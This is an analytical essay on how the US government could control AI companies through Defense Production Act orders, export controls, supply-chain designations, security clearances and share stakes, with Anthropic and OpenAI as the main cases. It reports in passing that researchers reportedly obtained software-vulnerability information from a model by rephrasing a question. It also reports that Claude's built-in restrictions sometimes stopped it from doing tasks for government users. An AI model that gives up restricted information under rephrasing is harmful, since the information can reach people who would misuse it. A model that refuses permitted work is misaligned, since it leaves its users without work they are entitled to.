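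A bill in the House would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Under the bill, the president could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would be a weak limit on a determined president, who decides when to declare a national emergency, but it would force the president to act publicly.

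### What the government could demand of Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. President Biden had already used the Act to require reports from AI developers, so Anthropic could not easily argue that it does not cover AI. But Biden relied on its information-gathering power, which is much milder than Title I. Rozenshtein argues that the legality of a Title I order would depend on whether the government wanted an existing product on the government's terms or a different product.

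Suppose the government wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, without the contract terms that forbid mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its lawyers would argue that this is the same product under a different contract, because the weights and capabilities are unchanged. They could rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is asking for something it does not supply. The regulations normally let a company refuse such a request.

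Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government here, and he is probably right. Anthropic has a better argument if the government uses only its priority power. Section 707 also bars a company from imposing worse terms on rated orders than on comparable unrated ones, which suggests that a priority order entitles the government only to equal treatment. But that argument gets weaker with every exception the company makes. Anthropic already offers national security customers versions of Claude that refuse less often when working with classified material, and a government lawyer would point to these as evidence that the limits are negotiable.

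An order to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain work would be harder to defend. Some federal agencies hold that the DPA can force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. The Act's definition of services also includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to compel companies to make new products, it should have written that clearly. Courts have lately been receptive to such arguments. Under the major questions doctrine, they doubt that Congress gave the executive a vast power through ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

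Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have a stronger legal case under the DPA, which does contain an express power to compel. Anthropic could also claim that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, but whether training a model counts as protected expression is unsettled.

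Many real demands would fall between these two. For example, AI companies also run separate filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers them. Turning off a filter changes more than a contract but requires no retraining, so each side could plausibly describe it in the way that suited its case. If Claude has learned to refuse a task, removing the contract terms will not make it cooperate, so officials who won the easier legal argument over contract terms might still need to win the harder one over retraining.

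If the government ordered Anthropic to hand over the weights permanently, Anthropic could also argue that the order amounted to a requisition of property. The original DPA allowed requisitions, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because a Commerce Department export control barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They reportedly took the finding to the White House, which led to the export control. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic first.

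The restriction covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, says it did so to ensure compliance. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A bank in New York might have had an Indian engineer using Fable 5, and Anthropic probably had no quick way to find out.

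The Commerce Department controls exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is more dangerous to defy than the DPA. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The act also exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. The company would have to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder to do in a few days.

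Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the directive. It called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. That Sunday, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was judging the risk. He also pointed out that companies used the same models to find flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurt defenders too.

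The standoff was unresolved on June 16. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic redeployed both models, but by October the company was warning investors that something similar could happen.

Neither Roytburg's article nor the report on the prospectus mentions Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has no published power to approve or reverse a shutdown. If the media reports are right, Amazon's researchers had more influence than the trust could have had over whether customers could use Fable 5 that week, although Amazon has no vote on Anthropic's directors.

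The directive put less strain on Anthropic's mission than an order to supply a model would have. A board may resent having to withdraw a release it thinks is safe, but waiting rarely conflicts with a duty to develop AI carefully. Directors face a much harder choice when ordered to supply a model for a use they consider dangerous.

### What directors must do on receiving an order

Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly cause it to break the law. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A board that knowingly defies a valid order breaches its duty of loyalty, and the company cannot exempt its directors from damages for that breach.

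The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute makes no exception to this rule. It governs how directors choose among lawful options, and defying a valid order is not lawful. Even if a director of Anthropic sincerely and correctly believed that supplying a model would endanger humanity, Delaware law would not allow the board to refuse.

Directors who refuse an order because their lawyers have advised them that it is invalid are not "knowingly" breaking the law. But a judge may disagree with the lawyers, so the directors are risking the company's money and perhaps prison for its executives. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI and whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

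Complying with an order before challenging it in court is much riskier if the company has to hand over the weights. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can cut off access after winning in court, but a copy in a government data center may be impossible to recover. A board that intends to sue should therefore offer access through the company's servers and ask the court to rule before any transfer.

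Directors can also decide to comply narrowly. The company can give the named agency exactly what the order requires, keep its usual limits for every other customer, and decline to retrain anything until a government order clearly requires it. It can keep records of how the agency uses the model if the order does not forbid this. It may not pretend to comply while secretly making the model worse, because that would be willful disobedience.

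Directors can object publicly, as long as they do not reveal classified information or break a valid secrecy order. A director who cannot accept complying, even under protest, can resign, but the order would remain in force and, as with the trustees, the remaining directors might be less willing to fight it.

### A board that opposes the order

Suppose the government issues a DPA order requiring an AI company to supply its best model to one defense agency without usage limits, and most of its directors think this is dangerous.

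1. The company's lawyers ask for the order in writing and establish whether it covers only the contract terms or also the filters and the model's training.
2. The company rejects the order on the grounds that it does not supply an unrestricted model and that the agency will not accept its regular terms. The Commerce Department overrules the rejection.
3. The board meets. It cannot lawfully vote to defy a valid order, so the majority votes to comply under protest and sue.
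4. The company asks a judge for a temporary restraining order. It has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair.
5. If the judge refuses, the agency gets the model while the case continues.

The company's mission does little to show that it is likely to win, but could help more to show harm. A company that has attracted customers and staff by promising to restrict its models can argue that supplying an unrestricted one would hurt its reputation in a way money could not repair. Anthropic would have another argument if the same government had called it a supply-chain risk, since Rozenshtein points out that this label is hard to reconcile with a claim that national defense depends on its technology.

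Executives could comply before the board meets, which would make much of this irrelevant. The people who control the servers know that section 707 protects them if they obey and that they could face prison if they refuse. The directors could dismiss a chief executive who acted without consulting them, but they could not undo the transfer.

At OpenAI, directors who wanted to sue could rely on the rule that they may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could also try to halt the release. A valid order would override the committee on release to that one agency, but the committee could still block an unrestricted public release.

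The committee's contract with OpenAI Group might also give the Foundation its own grounds to sue, because an order that bypasses the committee's right to approve safety decisions arguably injures the Foundation as well as the company. The Foundation would hardly be an independent plaintiff, though, while the two boards overlap so much.

A single board seat could decide whether Anthropic challenges an order in court. Suppose the four directors elected by the LTBT want to sue, and the three elected through the founders' votes want to comply quietly. With every seat filled, the board would vote 4 to 3 to sue. If the same order had arrived in July 2026, when only three of the directors elected by the trust were in office, the vote would have been 3 to 3, and the chief executive's tie-breaking vote might have blocked the lawsuit.

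Anthropic's trustees could replace any of their four directors who wavered, but they have no committee that can halt a release and probably could not sue the government. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to give in to the government than OpenAI's, because they may weigh stockholders' financial interests against the danger.

Under both structures, the agency gets the model unless a judge intervenes. The directors decide whether the company goes to court and whether it gives the government more than it must.

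A government may get what it wants without issuing an order. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make his threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. A threat does not legally bind the directors, so until an order arrives they can refuse and cite the company's mission without breaking any law. Anthropic did refuse in February, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

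## Control through contracts and security clearances

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, as any supplier may refuse a customer's. Refusing is harder when the customer can also shut the supplier out of other markets and decide who may know about its secret work. A government with these powers can come to direct an AI company without owning it or taking command of it.

### How a customer gains control

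Usage terms determine what a customer may do with a product. An AI company that sells its model under a policy forbidding automated targeting keeps some say over that use, but if the customer gets the policy removed, the customer's officials decide whether to use the model that way.

An agency could also pay to be the only user of a new model for a year. During that year nobody else would pay for the model or complain when the company changed it, so the company would have little reason to design it for anyone but the agency.

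A customer has power over a company because of the revenue it provides, whatever the contract says. A standard clause lets the federal government end most contracts for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the profit the company expected from the rest. A company that has hired staff and rented computing power for government work usually has more to lose from a disagreement than the agency does.

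The government can also threaten a company's business in markets unrelated to the contract. If it tells its other contractors to stop dealing with a supplier, the supplier can lose customers that had no dispute with it. This was probably the most serious threat to Anthropic.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon later used a version called Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

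In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with these limits in place. That fall, in talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

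Under such a provision, the law is the only limit on the customer. It also lets the government's own lawyers decide, often in secret, whether a doubtful use is lawful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold several large data sets about Americans, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person with far less effort than analysts would need. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

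The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, he had good reason to object, because a commander may not have time to wait for a vendor's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

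But a flat prohibition creates much less uncertainty than having to call the company, because the customer knows in advance what it cannot do and can buy another model for that work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to comply.

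Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon, own large stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power.

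Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei ran a rival company that had just lost the business, so his opinion is weak evidence of how good OpenAI's safeguards were. The deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position because the Pentagon could now get a frontier model elsewhere.

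The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply-chain risk the same day.

### What each court decided

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in federal court in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology, but only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use.

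On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. She found the company very likely to win its free speech and due process claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The ruling was provisional, and the government appealed it.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while the case proceeded, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. It did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court management of military procurement during an active conflict.

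In her final judgment on August 27, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

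On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

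The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement, since a company can be "any person" without being an "adversary". But the judges also disagreed about the facts and the Constitution. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had found one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, unremarkable because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

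Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, while Katsas thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas pointing out that Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The timing supports his account of what set off the dispute. Lin better explains why the government went so far, because wanting different contract terms cannot explain why it would forbid a defense contractor to use Claude in unrelated work. However, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

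| Government action | Effect on Anthropic | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | No federal agency may use its technology | Lin's judgment bars enforcement |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Military contractors must cut all commercial ties | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under section 3252 | No supplying of national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | No place in the Pentagon's supply chain, directly or through contractors | In force |

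The government's appeal of the March injunction was still open in October. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also settle whether the government may designate a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defense bill that would prohibit this.

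### What the rulings mean for a company's limits

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Winning would only protect the company's other business from the consequences of refusing the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling reduces that protection. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right, a company that restricts its products because of its mission also gives the government grounds to exclude it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. It has an interest in the outcome, but its reading of the opinion seems fair.

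A sincere mission does not help under this reading because the company's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic's mission even hurt its free-speech claim, because Katsas used the company's long record of calling safety "the core of Anthropic's mission" as evidence that its views had not caused the exclusion.

The exclusion can also spread well beyond what the ruling requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. A contractor may lawfully use Claude for a commercial client and another model for the Pentagon, but keeping the two apart takes effort. Some will find it easier to drop Claude, and no court can order them to use it again.

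### Whether the mission structure did any work

Anthropic's managers decided to refuse. Lin describes months of emails between Amodei and Michael during the negotiations, a meeting that Amodei and the company's head of policy attended, and a public statement by Amodei, but mentions no board vote or involvement by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The directors may well have discussed the matter privately, but there is no public evidence that they or the trustees overruled a manager who wanted to accept.

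Anthropic invoked its mission in court, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", but a company with no special legal form could have made the same argument. The business judgment rule would probably have been enough for the directors to defend the refusal against stockholders, even if Anthropic were not a public benefit corporation (PBC).

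The trust might have mattered if Amodei had wanted to accept. The trustees could have threatened to replace any of their directors who agreed with him. Managers who expect such a threat may never propose a deal that would provoke it. This kind of influence leaves no record, so the lack of public evidence does not prove the trust was irrelevant.

On paper, OpenAI's mission structure is stronger than Anthropic's in some respects, yet OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its leaders may have believed that the agreed safeguards were good enough. But the two companies' different responses to the Pentagon can be explained at least as well by their chief executives' views as by their legal forms.

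### A company that needed the money

Government contracts reportedly brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them. The threat to its business with other customers was much more serious. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Suppose a smaller AI company takes in $1 billion a year, $600 million of it from the Pentagon. It spends $900 million a year, mostly on computing power it has already agreed to rent, and has $250 million in reserve.

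- Before the dispute it makes $100 million a year.
- If it refuses the Pentagon's terms and loses the contracts, it earns $400 million and loses $500 million a year.
- Its reserve lasts six months.

Anthropic waited six months between Trump's directive and Lin's final judgment. With the same wait, the smaller company would run out of money at about the time it won, and the judgment would not restore its contracts. A company of that size with Anthropic's mix of customers would have less than $10 million a year in government business at stake.

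The dependent company's directors might reasonably conclude that accepting the terms was the only way for the company to survive and continue its mission. A PBC's balancing duty would protect that decision. A trust could replace the directors, but the new ones would face the same financial position. The directors would have had a better chance to protect the mission years earlier, when they decided how much government work to accept and how much computing power to rent for it.

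### How classified work changes who governs

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage limits were in force. A facility clearance allows a company to receive classified information and subjects it to the federal industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, which affect who can help run the company.

The company's senior manager, the chair of its board and the officials responsible for security and insider threats must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. The company must either get its other directors and senior officers cleared or formally exclude them from access to classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the named director does not need and will not receive classified information, and that the director's position does not allow them to adversely affect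 the company's classified work.

That last statement is hard to reconcile with a mission structure, which exists to let someone interfere with work they consider dangerous. A director who has accepted exclusion can still vote on the company's budget and its chief executive. But if the director tries to stop a classified project, the government could argue that the resolution was untrue and that the company's clearance is in doubt.

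Suppose Anthropic is developing a classified version of Claude, and the board has excluded the four trust-elected directors from the project. The other three supervise it as a committee. The trust still elects a majority of the board, but that majority cannot know enough about the project to supervise it.

The government also decides who gets a security clearance. Nobody has a right to one, and since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Department of the Navy v. Egan, courts have been very reluctant to review a refusal. Officials cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but they could withdraw a clearance that the job requires. Anthropic would then probably have to replace him, move its classified work into a subsidiary under someone else, or give up that work.

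### Trustees and directors who cannot be told

Under security clearance rules, a parent must normally hold a clearance at the same level as its subsidiary or accept formal exclusion. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so officials would probably treat the foundation as a parent.

If the government excluded the Foundation from classified work, most of its directors might still learn about that work as directors of OpenAI Group. They could not share it with Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who sits only on the Foundation's board, unless he had his own clearance and access to the project. The company could therefore be forbidden to tell the person with the most independent view of its safety. His committee would keep its formal power to halt a release, but could not easily use that power on a model it didn't know about.

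The LTBT is harder to categorize, because it elects most of Anthropic's board without owning the company in the ordinary sense. Officials could ask to exclude the trustees on the grounds that they control the people who control the company. Some trustees may already hold clearances from their government work, but they would also need an official reason to see the particular information, called a need to know. The government may decide that they can choose directors without seeing it.

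Telling only some of the trustees would not solve the problem. Suppose two of the four trustees in office in October 2026 learned that Anthropic was doing something dangerous for the Pentagon. They would need a third vote to appoint a new director, but could not lawfully tell the other two why the appointment was urgent.

Foreign citizens can almost never get a clearance. A trust or foundation meant to act for all humanity can therefore supervise classified work only through its American members.

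If foreign investors have power over a company, the government may require further changes before it grants a facility clearance. When they have little influence, a board resolution limiting their access may be enough. When they can appoint directors, the government may require government-approved outside directors and a security committee of cleared board members. When they own or control the company, it can require a proxy agreement. The owners then hand most of their voting power to government-approved American citizens with clearances, who run the company independently. The owners keep the profits and a say over a few major decisions, such as a sale, a merger or bankruptcy.

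Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a foreign owner with that much power, so the government would have little basis under these rules to demand a proxy board from either company. But proxy boards are a familiar way to separate ownership from control, and officials could ask for something similar as a condition of very sensitive work. For example, they could ask the LTBT to let cleared proxies cast its votes for directors. The trustees could refuse, and should probably doubt whether the trust's purpose allowed them to agree, but Anthropic might lose the work if they did refuse.

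Trustees and foundation directors have the most influence before the company signs a classified contract, when they can still ask which uses it will allow and who will be able to check them. Afterwards they can ask for unclassified facts, such as how much revenue the work brings in and how many staff work on it. They can also try to get access for at least one director they trust to refuse, although the government could decline to clear that person.

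## Government purchase, gift or seizure of shares

Shares can give a government as much power over a company as contracts and clearances can, or none, depending on the rights attached to them. An economic stake brings dividends and a gain if the price rises. A veto lets the holder block certain decisions, and board control lets it choose the people who make the rest. A government can hold any of these without the others, so the percentage it owns is a poor guide to who will run the company. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could keep all their powers if the US government owned a large economic stake, but they would lose their most important one if it took the right to elect directors.

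### Stakes without control

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. It paid with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, so Congress did not have to approve new spending, as a speaker explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The government became Intel's largest shareholder, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

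A similar deal would leave the mission structures of Anthropic and OpenAI intact. Their managers might still face political pressure, but the government can apply that without owning shares. President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned none of the company.

OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report summarized in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly first suggested the idea in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that he has raised it with Trump and two cabinet secretaries. He wants other AI companies to give similar stakes, but as of July,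 Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

The talks had produced no terms by July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, and no agreement appears to have followed. That leaves open who would vote the shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions that they could go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Depending on the rules, that could spread the votes among millions of people or leave them with whoever manages the accounts.

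A gift of ordinary stock would not affect the Foundation's power to choose directors. But a 5% stake is well above the 2% needed to sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty at an unlisted public benefit corporation (PBC), so the government would become one of the few parties that could bring such a suit. Officials could argue, for example, that the directors had neglected the public benefit by refusing military work. They would probably lose, but few companies want a legal fight with their regulator.

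The PBC form might even make the gift easier. An ordinary company's stockholders could reasonably ask why the board had given away $43 billion of stock, but OpenAI's directors could answer that sharing the gains from AI with the public is part of the mission.

The offer also came when OpenAI needed the government's goodwill. A week earlier, it had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Axios points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a release. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that the government already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them" and doubts that it could regulate neutrally as an owner. A stake could make officials more lenient about safety, which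 is a different danger from a takeover.

Trump's own proposal is vaguer. On June 5, 2026, he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He later spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Neither remark specified a percentage, a price or voting rights. Trump called for a national sovereign wealth fund in a 2025 executive order, but DeHaven notes that only Congress can create one. The Intel deal shows that the government can hold shares without such a fund.

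### Vetoes

The government's holding in U.S. Steel is much smaller than its Intel stake but gives it more control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share as a condition of the deal. The share has no claim on profits. It lets the president block specific decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing certain plants early. The government can also appoint one director.

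A veto can work like a command, because a government that can block a plant's closure can in practice order it to stay open. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use the golden share.

A golden share in Anthropic could work the same way. If the company needed federal consent to withdraw a model from a government customer, the government could make it keep supplying that model. If it needed consent to tighten its usage policy, it could not restrict a newly discovered dangerous use without permission. The directors elected by the LTBT would keep their seats and duties, but they could no longer make these decisions alone.

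The government had unusual leverage over U.S. Steel because it could have blocked a foreign purchase of the company on national security grounds. It would need different leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, such as a contract or an export restriction. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* describes the golden share as the first of more than a dozen direct stakes the administration has taken, so companies have reason to expect requests for stakes.

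### Senator Sanders's 50% plan

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill that would go much further, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would make every company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue hand over half its stock as a tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would halve each existing holder's percentage. Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion.

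The bill would affect mission structures because it would give the government half of every class of stock, including control shares. It would override any clause in a company's certificate of incorporation that limits new shares or requires approval for them. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, only the Foundation can consent to more Class N stock, whose holders elect OpenAI Group's directors. The bill would give the government as much Class N stock as the Foundation has, even without the Foundation's consent.

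Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share, which elects the trust's directors, and a second Class F share, which gives the founders their majority. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% of the general vote equally, the votes would change like this:

| Holder | General votes now | General votes under the bill | Class T votes under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | 50.1% | 25.05% | None |
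| Class A stockholders | 49.9% | 24.95% | None |
| The trust | None | None | 50% |
| Government | None | 50% | 50% |

Many small stockholders never vote, so the government's half would usually be a majority of the general votes cast. The government could probably win the three board seats that the founders now control. The trust's four seats would be deadlocked. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office until their successors are elected, so the trust's current directors could remain. But the trustees could no longer replace a director who gave in to pressure. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian for a company whose stockholders are deadlocked over directors.

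A company that refused to hand over its shares would be worse off, because the penalty for underpaying appears to raise the government's share of each class from 50% to 60%. That would end the deadlock by giving the government a majority.

Other parts of the bill would change who sits on these boards:

- Seven commissioners, chosen by the president from lists supplied by Congress, would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed.
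- Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from liability for doing so, even where a PBC's balancing duty required something else.
- An AI company could not share a director with an organization that is not an AI company. Anthropic's Vas Narasimhan would have to choose between its board and running the drug company Novartis. The OpenAI Foundation would probably have to end the overlap between its board and OpenAI Group's, which its critics have long wanted.

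Sanders wants the government to get votes as well as money from its shares. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that the government could use its votes to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Commissioners would cast those votes, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which is meant to keep them independent. But the Supreme Court has been weakening such limits on dismissal for years, so a president might be able to replace commissioners who voted against the president's wishes.

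The bill relies on the taxing power, so the government would pay nothing for the shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends this approach with a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent supports taxes paid in goods, but the shells, unlike shares, carried no vote in a company. The Constitution also requires Congress, unlike a state, to divide direct taxes on property among the states by population. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, but opponents would say it is a tax on owning stock. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also raises practical problems, including how many companies count as AI companies.

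In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill expires when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Sanders could reintroduce the bill with better prospects, but it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

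### Porcaro's argument for a cheap seizure

The government might also take only the control shares. On November 10, 2026, nine days before Anthropic's stock began trading, Keith Porcaro (2026) argued in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that this could be surprisingly cheap. His argument has four premises:

1. The government can take almost any kind of private property, including stock, if it pays just compensation.
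2. Whoever holds Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares controls the company.
3. Neither share has any claim on the company's money.
4. Compensation depends on the value of the property taken, and the other stockholders would keep their shares.

It follows that the government could take control of Anthropic for far less than the company is worth.

Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, while taking 51% would cost $102 million and still let the government replace the board. In a company with control shares, the government could take those alone. The table applies each approach to Anthropic at its target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The last two rows assume that a court values control at 10% or 1% of the whole company, figures chosen only to show the scale.

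| What the government takes | Porcaro's company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
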